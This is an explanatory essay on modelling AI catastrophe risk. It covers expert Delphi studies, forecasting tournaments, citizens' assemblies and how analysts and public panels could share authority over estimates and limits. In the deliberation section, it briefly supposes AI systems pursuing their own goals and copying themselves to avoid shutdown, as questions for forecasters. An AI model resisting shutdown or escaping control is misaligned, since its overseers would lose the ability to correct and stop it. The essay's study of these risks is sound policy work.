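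Murray and colleagues have made one prediction that others could check. One of their models implies that the number of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock up a victim's data and threaten to publish it) per attacker will rise substantially once AI systems can solve nearly all the tasks in a particular benchmark. They expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. If it did not appear, that would count against the model. If it did, it would be difficult to say how much was due to AI, because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time. The prediction also concerns a common crime rather than a rare disaster.

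### Comparing safeguards

The modellers reply that decision makers need help now, and that a model can be useful without predicting the future accurately. Giving the third step a probability of 0.2 provides critics with a specific number to dispute, whereas a claim that AI could "significantly" help attackers is hard to disprove. Sensitivity analysis can also show modellers where more research would be worth funding.

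The best argument for these models is that they can help developers choose between safeguards. Suppose a developer can afford one safeguard, which would return an attacker's chance of success at one step to what it was without AI. Protecting the first step would cut the expected loss from $192 million to $160 million, while protecting the second or third would cut it to $96 million. If there were forty attempts instead of four, all these losses would be ten times larger, but protecting the first step would still reduce the loss least. The developer can therefore choose sensibly without knowing how often attacks will happen, provided that attackers don't switch to another method.

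Partly for this reason, the workshop participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Climate scientists and epidemiologists also combine models, and when the results differ, they can look for the assumption responsible. As with the Black Forest panels, agreement among AI catastrophe models would be less reassuring if they all relied on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

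The workshop paper acknowledges that a model has to meet a higher standard when it is used to enforce a threshold. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $100 million a year. Protecting the third step would bring the expected loss in the example down to $96 million, which is within the limit. With five attempts a year instead of four, the expected loss would be $120 million and the developer would be over the limit.

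## What deliberation has done to judgments about AI danger

AI risk models depend on experts' opinions, so it matters whether experts change those opinions when they hear each other's reasons. Researchers have studied this several times since 2022. They have done much less of this work with the public, and mostly on questions other than catastrophe.

### A Delphi with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and each expert rated the severity only of those they said they knew about.

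To rate a risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Putting 15 points there meant giving such an outcome a 15 percent chance by 2030. The experts did this twice, first assuming nobody added safeguards specific to AI, and then assuming governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

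In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's earlier answers and the written reasons for them, without names. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert predicted that by 2030 AI systems would be able to finish engineering jobs of 40 to 80 hours and sustain a sophisticated attack on a country's infrastructure. Another wrote that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values built into it. Nobody had to defend an unusual rating, so the experts could read both comments without changing their own answers.

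The panel estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. It rated dangerous capabilities highest at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyber attacks at 21 percent. With safeguards, its estimates for both fell to about 12 percent, but it put no risk below 5 percent.

These results describe the panel's final judgments, but they don't show how much the comments changed anyone's mind, which is what one would most like to know about a deliberation. After three rounds, the experts largely agreed that users and the public were the most exposed, and that developers and governments should act. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which a risk model needs as an input, especially for risks with no historical record.

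There are good reasons to treat the percentages with caution. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these volunteers rated their own specialities. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, for which the estimated chance of catastrophe was still 12 percent after safeguards. The percentages also depend on how catastrophe was defined. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for financial catastrophe from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. Readers may think "catastrophe" means a million deaths when the expert was thinking of fraud.

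The panel included none of the people it considered most exposed. The 1996 committee would have wanted them involved before anyone chose the 24 risks or decided what counted as a catastrophe.

### Four months of argument

An earlier project aimed to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. It was a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

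The median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 percent for catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Participants could earn money for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming their existing views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

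The tournament's format may be partly to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time interest in the subject had faded. Another had wanted to discuss disagreements on calls and doubted that written comment threads were adequate. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51 percent for specialists and 19 percent for superforecasters. If the format did matter, the tournament is weaker evidence about well-run discussions than about slow written exchanges.

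### Eight weeks with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, wrote forecasts and talked, sometimes on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

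The worried group's median fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Even the worried group's fall overstates the effect of argument, because three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them. Both also thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

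The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent might see a 20 percent chance of a reassuring event that would lower their estimate to about 6 percent. If the event did not happen, their estimate would rise to about 30 percent. The question is informative because the two answers lead to very different estimates, although their probability-weighted average is still 25 percent.

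One of the best questions they found was whether outside testers would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the disagreement was therefore about things that nobody could observe by 2030.

This suggests that more discussion may not give a risk model a single agreed probability, but people may still be able to agree on policy without one. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 percent chance, since both were far too high. The PCB negotiators of the 1980s also found a policy they could accept without settling the science. The project had only 22 participants, many of whom came through the study's funder and its wider circle, so its results don't show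 how common the sceptic's view is.

### Who turned out to be right so far

By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for specialists.

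Across all 38 questions, the worried group was about as accurate as the other, and the institute found almost no relation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risk. Someone who foresees rapid progress can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone, so the results don't show that the worried people were right about the danger. Combining forecasts did help, since the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but a simple rule that extended existing trends did at least as well as the median.

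The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel answered a question from the first survey again a year later. Repeating questions can track how opinion changes as AI improves. But the survey is a poll in which respondents write down their reasons, and it can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the news.

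The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about harm on two scales. The table shows the answers alongside the earlier ones.

| Who answered | Harm from AI | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
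| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Same experts, if AI progress is slow | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Same experts, if AI progress is rapid | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | 1% |
| Worried group, Forecasting Research Institute | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
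| Sceptics in the same project | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in the questions' definitions of disaster and assumptions about progress. A $100 billion theft would count as a disaster in the study that reported 21.5 percent but not in the one that reported 1 percent, so a legislator who heard both figures might wrongly think that the experts contradict each other. Only the estimates in the last two rows answer the same question, and the gap between them is a real disagreement.

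Superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance of the smaller harm, slightly more than the experts did. The two groups could not agree about extinction in 2022, but they are now close on an event that would meet, or nearly meet, California's definition of a catastrophe. Because the participants and the question were different, it is impossible to say that anyone was persuaded.

### What the public has deliberated about

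Public opinion before deliberation is fairly clear. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Depending on the wording, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. This does not seem to come from unusually high estimates of the danger, since in the institute's 2026 survey the public gave the smaller harm a 35 percent chance, about half the superforecasters' figure.

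Deliberation could change either opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon in deliberative polls, a method Fishkin developed. But the recent polls on AI have not been about catastrophe. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States, another 52 from Colorado, and control groups. The design is strong, but the participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants. Any change in their opinions tells us about views on fairness in hiring or lending, and very little about views on catastrophe.

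A Swiss assembly the following month had a broader subject. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals for governing AI. According to the Center, the organisers started from 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. From those who were interested, the organisers chose a panel mixed in age, education, canton and interest in politics, which met over two weekends. The survey dealt mainly with how people use AI and what they think of it, according to the Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. It is a useful record of opinion before the assembly, but it could not show whether the discussions changed anyone's estimate of the risk of disaster.

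Most people who did discuss the danger directly had chosen to. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how members of Project Save the World, a campaign group, studied AI for five weeks from October 2025, reading at home before each session. Their recommendations, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), included a world assembly chosen by lot. They may well have been right, but people who had joined such a campaign were unlikely to conclude that the world was safe.

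*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the clearest before-and-after figures on extinction. It reports a survey of an audience at an evening event at Harvard, who heard a talk and then a conversation between two sides. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody restrained its development, rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards, and people became more confident in their answers. Those who already knew the subject changed their views less.

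One evening moved this audience's median by 20 points, while eight weeks moved the worried specialists' median by five and the sceptics' by almost nothing. The favourable explanation is that newcomers have more to learn, and the other is that they are more easily persuaded by a good speaker. The result fits both explanations equally well, and nobody can check the 70 percent against an outcome. The audience at a Harvard science book talk is also far from a random sample, and it heard a talk and a debate rather than questioning a model.

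How organisers ask for a number could matter as much as what participants hear. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. A reader who commented on the institute's announcement put the difference at a factor of a million, and an employee replied that its size had surprised the team. No argument in any of these projects had nearly as large an effect. If a citizens' panel supplied its own probabilities for a risk model, those numbers could therefore largely reflect how the questionnaire asked for them.

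### An assembly to set the pace

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed that companies should moderate the pace of the most advanced AI. Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that this agreement changes little, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

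Their argument turns on what kind of contest this is. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, and any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag. One who leaves does so out of fear that the others will. The following invented scores give the same structure to two AI developers, with the first developer's result in each cell:

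| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer goes slowly | 4 | 0 |
| First developer races | 3 | 1 |

If the chance that the rival goes slowly is *p*, going slowly is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so going slowly is better when *p* is above one half. The first developer therefore needs assurance that the rival will go slowly, rather than punishment. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe.

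Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators brought in by a company, using risk thresholds the company wrote, cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. An assembly that doesn't answer to companies or governments could be more credible. It would still depend on the evaluators for evidence, since randomly chosen citizens cannot inspect a model themselves. To choose a pace of AI development, rather than confirm that everyone is keeping to one, its members would also need to know how much a slower pace would reduce the danger.

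The argument fails if a developer would prefer winning alone to slowing down together. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would be worth 4*p* + 1, which is always more than the 4*p* from slowing down, so no amount of assurance would help. Hendrix reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that month, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader.

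Whether that answer persuades a government depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the experts could not agree on. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well, and a catastrophe would subtract 100. Winning alone is then worth less than 4 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent. A leader who accepted the sceptics' 0.12 percent would still want to race, and one who accepted the worried group's 20 percent would badly want a way to stop. A leader who thought a catastrophe would subtract much more than 100 would want to stop at a lower probability. The stag hunt fairly describes the contest only for people who already hold certain views about the risk.

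The strongest published case for giving citizens' assemblies a narrower role appeared seven weeks before the proposal. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) is sympathetic to assemblies and wants them to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear. They can do this slowly and thoughtfully because it does not ordinarily require diagnosing an urgent technical problem. Xiyue cites the French climate convention, whose members worked out policies to meet an existing emissions target.

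This seems right about an assembly's strengths, but it raises a difficulty for setting the pace, because that involves both jobs. Citizens could decide to accept at most a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Somebody else would then have to judge whether the next AI system exceeds that limit, and the 22 people in the institute's project would have split into two camps on that question.

Time is another problem. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, would be right if the world had a few years, but that it may not have that long. Acting early also carries a risk. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. The assembly might have decided that air pollution was urgent and climate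 change could wait, and governments might have quoted that decision for decades. The post also predicts that in most countries the risk of losing control of AI would not come up unless the organisers raised it, which would give whoever wrote the briefing a great deal of influence.

The institutions are still at an early stage. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

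### The missing trial

None of these exercises followed the process the 1996 committee envisioned. The experts exchanged probabilities, and the citizens discussed policies or listened to speakers. No published account describes a panel of lay people questioning an AI risk model and having the modellers revise it.

Simulating such a panel with AI agents would be cheaper, but there is little reason to trust the result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers gave AI agents the survey records of real respondents and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents did not match the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

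A real trial could be small. A panel chosen by lot could receive a model like the invented one in which AI raises the expected annual loss to cyber attacks from $40 million to $192 million. Its members might ask who supplied the figure for the second step, why the model assigns no loss to a delayed hospital operation, or what would happen if attackers switched to another method. The modellers would rerun the model and give the panel the answers. A second group, assigned at random, would get the same briefing and model but no power to change the model.

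Organisers would record each person's estimates and preferred safeguards at the start, after the briefing and at the end. They would ask for some estimates as odds and others as percentages. They would keep every version of the model, so that outsiders could see whether the panel had changed anything that affected the result. The drinking water negotiators worked with their technical advisers in much this way.

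## Would joining them blur both?

Letting a panel make modellers revise an AI risk model can make the model worse. Critics of combining analysis with public deliberation fear that people's preferences will influence the probability estimates, that the modellers' framing of the problem will influence what the public thinks it is choosing, and that nobody will be accountable for the result.

### Leaks, steering and blame

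In the invented cyber scenario, AI raises the rate of billion-dollar attacks to 0.192 a year. That figure depends partly on the experts' judgment that an attacker has a 0.4 chance of succeeding at the second step. Suppose a panel that wants AI to slow down keeps asking whether 0.4 is cautious enough, until the experts raise it to 0.6. The rate then rises to 0.288. If the developer's staff had questioned the experts instead and talked them down to 0.3, the rate would have been 0.144. Readers would take either figure for an expert estimate.

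Well-meant caution can have the same effect. If the experts raise each of the three chances by a quarter to be safe, the rate nearly doubles, to 0.375. A regulator who mistakes the higher rate for a best estimate may add another safety margin, and then nobody can tell how much caution the decision contains.

Pressure can also push estimates down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, works by consensus. Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that this has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. Scientists' own reluctance to sound alarmist might also explain the understatement, so it doesn't prove that politics changed the numbers.

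Analysts can also steer the public. If modellers show a panel the three steps of an attack and ask which one to protect, they have already assumed that the developer will release the AI system. Panel members may believe they approved the release when they only picked a safeguard.

One complaint in the 1998 debate over the committee's book, to which Webler contributed, was that risk assessment treats danger like a card game, in which somebody works out the odds and then everyone discusses whether to play. Some environmentalists would rather begin with the alternatives, including doing nothing, and act against a serious possible harm before the evidence is certain. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) makes the related argument that the word "risk" implies that someone is willing to accept the danger and encourages long studies, during which the danger can remain.

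If a disaster follows a joint decision, each party can deflect blame. The modellers can say that the panel chose the assumptions, the panel can say that it relied on the experts, and the regulator can say that it followed the procedure. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney has argued that risk analysis can legitimise decisions already made. Opponents of the East Liverpool incinerator suspected this when the test burns began. A joint process could legitimise such decisions more effectively than an expert report, because they would seem to have both scientific and public approval.

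Adding more science and more participants doesn't necessarily help. According to *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the two together often produce "irreducible discord and confusion".

### The case for keeping them apart

Under strict separation, specialists would finish their estimates without hearing what anyone wants, and the public or its representatives would then decide what to do without changing those estimates.

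There are good reasons to keep analysis and deliberation separate. Evidence can show that an estimate is wrong no matter how many people voted for it, and expertise doesn't entitle scientists to decide how much danger other people should accept. Separation therefore protects scientists and the public from each other's preferences.

A separate estimate is also useful to people who disagree, because a cautious government, a bold one and an insurance company can all start from 0.192 and add their own margins. If the figure already includes one panel's caution, they can't remove it.

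A separate estimate is also easier to learn from. If attacks turn out to be much more common than 0.192 a year, the modellers know they made a mistake and can look for it. If the figure was a compromise between what the experts believed and what the panel wanted, the modellers won't know whether the error came from the evidence or the bargaining.

This last argument is strongest for catastrophes. There are no past AI catastrophes to check an estimate against, so if a preference had influenced the estimate, the bias could go uncorrected for decades.

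The 1996 National Academies committee accepted some of this. In its book, it calls analysis the best source of "reliable, replicable information" about hazards. An estimate is hardly replicable if it depends on who took part. The House of Lords had a similar worry about the British nuclear waste committee, whose members it thought ill-equipped to judge the science.

### Values that are already inside

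The committee replied that strict separation is impossible because people make value judgments throughout the analysis. The National Research Council warned that judgments made at each step can become "lightning rods for conflict" if the people affected find them unacceptable. In the cyber model, before any expert gave a probability, somebody had already decided to count dollars and leave out delayed hospital treatment. Excluding the public from that decision would leave it to the modellers without making it neutral.

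The other part of the reply is that outsiders can improve the facts, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers could have done after Chernobyl. Experimental support for this is weaker than it may look. Raymond Tennant, of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, had seven groups of researchers predict the results of rodent cancer tests on 44 chemicals. The most accurate group used all the available information about each chemical instead of one or a few measures. Advocates of participation have cited this as a reason to include citizens' knowledge, but every group consisted of researchers, so the experiment didn't test what citizens could add.

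The committee's reply shows that an analysis can't be free of values, but it doesn't follow that values should affect every part of it. Troxell and colleagues insist that risk assessment is political, yet they still distinguish a probability from a risk. A probability describes uncertainty about an event that somebody has already chosen to study. It becomes part of a risk when people relate it to what they value and to a decision they have to make.

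Suppose an expert began to want a different result without learning anything new. It would be natural for their list of important harms to change, but something would have gone wrong if their 0.4 changed too.

The test is harder to apply when no one can tell from the evidence which model is right, as at the low end of the dioxin curve. A specialist who must give a single answer may then choose the more cautious model, or the less costly one, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The remedy is to report the result under each model and leave the choice of which to act on to someone with the authority to make it.

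In the 1998 debate, a defender of the committee's book added that an estimate of risk is not a rule for making decisions, and that governments already use many different rules. Some set a limit and add a margin of safety, some weigh risks against benefits, and others need no estimate at all, such as a ban on any food additive that causes cancer in animals. The defender suggested that scientists and citizens deliberate about the rules, including what each one assumes and what it would do in practice. This is a good answer to the complaint about the card game, because people could decide whether to use odds before anybody calculated them.

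The same contribution warned that analysts often leave out harms they can't estimate, then treat the total as if those harms had been studied and found to be zero. An AI risk model that covers only financial losses makes this mistake likely.

### Writing a disaster and pricing it

Nobody can give a probability to an event that no one has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central weakness of current AI risk analysis. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their proposal is meant to move events from the third group into the second before they happen.

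An agency, such as a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, describing who does what and in what order. Ideally, the account includes a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. Underwriters, who normally price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds their figures to those for events that have already occurred, publishes the account and the new total for decision makers to use, and begins another round.

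A US terrorism insurance programme already does part of this by describing an attack that has never happened and asking insurers what they would lose. But it asks mainly about damage, and for AI the probability is likely to be harder to estimate.

As in the cyber model, each kind of event adds its frequency multiplied by its average damage to the yearly total. Suppose known events cost $100 million a year. The writers then describe a new kind of attack, which the underwriters expect once in fifty years at a cost of $5 billion:

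0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million a year

The new attack doubles the total. If analysts had a one-in-four chance of thinking of it without organised speculation, they would on average count $25 million of the new loss and miss $75 million.

This calculation assumes that the underwriters are right, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the gain from speculation against the underwriters' own estimates rather than the true risk. They allow for errors in the estimates of damage but assume that these errors cancel out on average. If underwriters consistently exaggerated, each new story would make the total worse.

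### Why the underwriters should work alone

A writer can make an imaginary disaster as large as they like. Suppose a story involves $10 billion of damage and the underwriters expect such an event once in a thousand years. The story then adds $10 million a year to the total. If the writer raises the damage to $1 trillion and the frequency stays the same, the story adds $1 billion a year, perhaps enough by itself to make a regulator halt the technology. But underwriters who judge the new version for themselves may decide that so large a disaster would happen only once in a million years, in which case it adds $1 million a year.

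The frequency is therefore the only check on an exaggerated story, and it stops working if the writers also persuade the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the two jobs apart. They add that an exaggerated estimate is most likely to cause a false alarm in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average it with.

Carpenter and colleagues' model makes this argument precise, but it doesn't prove that independence works better. It assumes that the two groups are independent and doesn't compare this with having them work together. It also assumes that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows, but underwriters might instead dismiss anything unfamiliar. If the trillion-dollar disaster really would happen once in a thousand years, they would then miss almost all of the $1 billion expected annual loss.

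Keeping the writers and underwriters completely apart would cause another problem. A story set in a particular city on a particular morning will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, so an underwriter could honestly put its probability near zero even if similar disasters were quite likely. The two groups have to communicate to settle how much an event can differ from the story and still count as the same kind.

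The model therefore weakens the case for one version of the analytic-deliberative approach, in which the same group chooses the scenarios, discusses how frightening they are and then votes on the probabilities. It fits better with Renn's three-step model, which also gives different jobs to different people, and with the 1996 committee's loop, since Carpenter and colleagues expect speculation and underwriting to inform each other from round to round.

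Members of the public could join the writers. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams because people tend to imagine disasters that resemble familiar ones or belong to their own field. A hospital manager might describe a failure that a security specialist would not think of. The underwriters could send the writers questions about the facts of a story, but would record their estimates before hearing the writers' views on the numbers.

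A panel could also provide information about people's aversion to risk, which the model lacks. Carpenter and colleagues assume a risk-neutral decision maker, who would consider a 1-in-100 chance of losing $100 billion no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Panel members who disagree could say how much worse they consider the gamble.

The model also includes a rule for when to stop. The agency should keep commissioning stories as long as the expected benefit of another one, such as a better estimate or a new safeguard, exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the benefit depends on a disaster that nobody has thought of yet.

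### Who decides what

The following division of authority would give a panel of citizens chosen by lot no say over the probabilities and the experts no say over the value choices. The regulator is a public body with the power to stop a release.

| Question | Who contributes | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to model | Panel, affected groups, and specialists who know what is possible | Panel |
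| Which scenarios to write | Anyone can propose one, and writers from varied backgrounds develop them | Scenario writers, who must give reasons for rejecting a proposal |
| How to structure the model | Modellers, outside reviewers, and panel members who question the assumptions | Each team of modellers, for its own model |
| How likely each step is | Specialists and forecasters, after hearing factual questions and evidence from others | The specialists and forecasters |
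| What evidence is good enough | Auditors, modellers and panel | Regulator, before it sees the results |
| How much risk is tolerable | Panel, with comparisons supplied by modellers | Regulator or legislature, which must give reasons for departing from the panel's advice |
| How to balance false alarms against missed dangers | Specialists on how often each error occurs, affected groups on what it costs them | Panel, within the law |

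The standard of evidence has its own row because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model good enough for comparing safeguards may not be good enough for enforcing a limit. If the regulator set the standard after seeing the results, it could demand stronger evidence for results it disliked than for results it liked.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also wanted to separate the people who build models from those who check them. Some thought that AI developers should have to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would test, challenge or extend using their own information. They agreed that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

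This arrangement makes blame easier to assign. If attackers succeed at the second step far more often than the experts expected, the experts have to explain why. If an attack causes a serious harm that nobody modelled, the panel has to explain why its list left that harm out. The regulator answers for the decision as a whole. This only works if someone records who made each choice and when.

Some disputes will still cross the boundaries. Suppose the panel wants the model to include a loss of public trust in hospitals, but the specialists say they can't estimate it. The panel can keep it on the list even if the specialists decline to give a number. The final account should then name the harm and say that nobody has estimated it, so that readers don't assume it is zero.

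### A limit of one attack in ten years

Suppose the panel would tolerate 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years on average, and the regulator adopts this as the limit. The experts' best estimate is 0.192, but they say the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4. The AI system could therefore be anywhere from half the limit to four times the limit.

The panel can decide who bears the doubt. It might choose one of these rules:

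| Rule | Figure to compare with 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the risk is tolerable | 0.4 | Hold the system back |
| Act on the best estimate | 0.192 | Hold the system back |
| The regulator must show that the risk is too high | 0.05 | Allow the release |

The evidence doesn't show which rule is right. The consequences of doubt fall on the developer and people who would have benefited from the system under the first rule, and on the people an attack would harm under the last.

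The choice also affects which safeguards are enough. Returning the attacker's chance of success at the third step to its old value would halve the best estimate, to 0.096. If it halved the other estimates too, the new range would be 0.025 to 0.2. The developer could then release the system under the middle rule but not under the strict one. Protecting the second step as well would lower the top of the range to 0.1, which is the limit.

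The panel has no authority to set the range. Members who want the system released can't cut the top from 0.4 to 0.09, and members who fear it can't raise the bottom to 0.11. Members can ask why the top is so high, or whether all the experts work for the same few companies. If a question reveals a mistake, the experts revise the range and give their reasons.

The panel can properly affect the width of the range in one way, by advising the regulator on how confident experts must be that it includes the true rate. Experts will give a wider range if they must be 99 percent confident than if they need only be 90 percent confident, but panel members can't choose the numbers in either range.

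A more exact version of the calculation separates the two jobs completely. Suppose the experts think there is a 70 percent chance that the true rate is above 0.1, and the panel considers missing a real danger nine times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the expected harm is:

Hold the system back: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

Release it: 0.7 × 9 = 6.3

Holding the system back is much better. With a ratio of nine to one, it is better whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 10 percent. If one group of experts put that chance at 20 percent and another at 90 percent, both estimates would lead to the same decision, and the panel wouldn't need to settle the disagreement. The 70 percent estimate comes from the experts and the nine-to-one ratio from the panel, so a critic can see whether to challenge the experts or the panel.

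The rule about doubt matters only when the range crosses the limit. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.12 and 0.3, all three rules would block the release, whereas all three would allow it if the range narrowed to between 0.05 and 0.09.

If panel members learn the range before they choose a limit or a rule, they may choose one that gives the result they want. It would be safer to fix both before anyone sees an estimate for the system being judged. The 1996 committee would object that people learn what they value partly by seeing the analysis, and a panel might reasonably change its mind after learning what a limit would require giving up. One compromise is to let the panel practise on an older AI system, and to apply any later change in the limit or rule only to the next system. Jackson and colleagues note that limits fixed in advance probably require simpler and more repeatable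 models than exploratory work does.

The panel also has to specify what its limit covers. The 0.192 figure is for a single kind of attack. If the panel meant to tolerate 0.1 catastrophes a year from all uses of AI, this scenario should get only part of that allowance.

### When everyone is affected

A nuclear waste site affects an identifiable local community, so Britain's committee could recommend that communities volunteer to host one, receive benefits and keep a right to withdraw. An AI catastrophe could reach people anywhere, so they can't withdraw from the risk, and no town can accept it in return for local benefits.

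Renn and colleagues concluded that randomly chosen panels do not suit risks that fall mainly on one group. That objection applies less to a catastrophe that threatens everyone. But a panel from one country can't speak for people in another, which is one reason Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents all of humanity.

The danger may also reach everyone but affect some people more than others. Troxell and colleagues argue that the usual questions in engineering (what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow) leave out much of what matters, and that assessments of existential risk especially need a wider view. They would also ask who bears the harm and who benefits, how the harm is spread over time, and whether people consented to the danger or had a say in it. They would record uncertainty about what kinds of harm are possible, too.

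A rate of 0.192 attacks a year is the same whether the victims are banks that can absorb the loss or small clinics that would close. The panel could set a separate, lower limit for attacks on clinics. That would be a judgment about fairness, and the experts could still estimate the rates for banks and clinics without making that judgment themselves.

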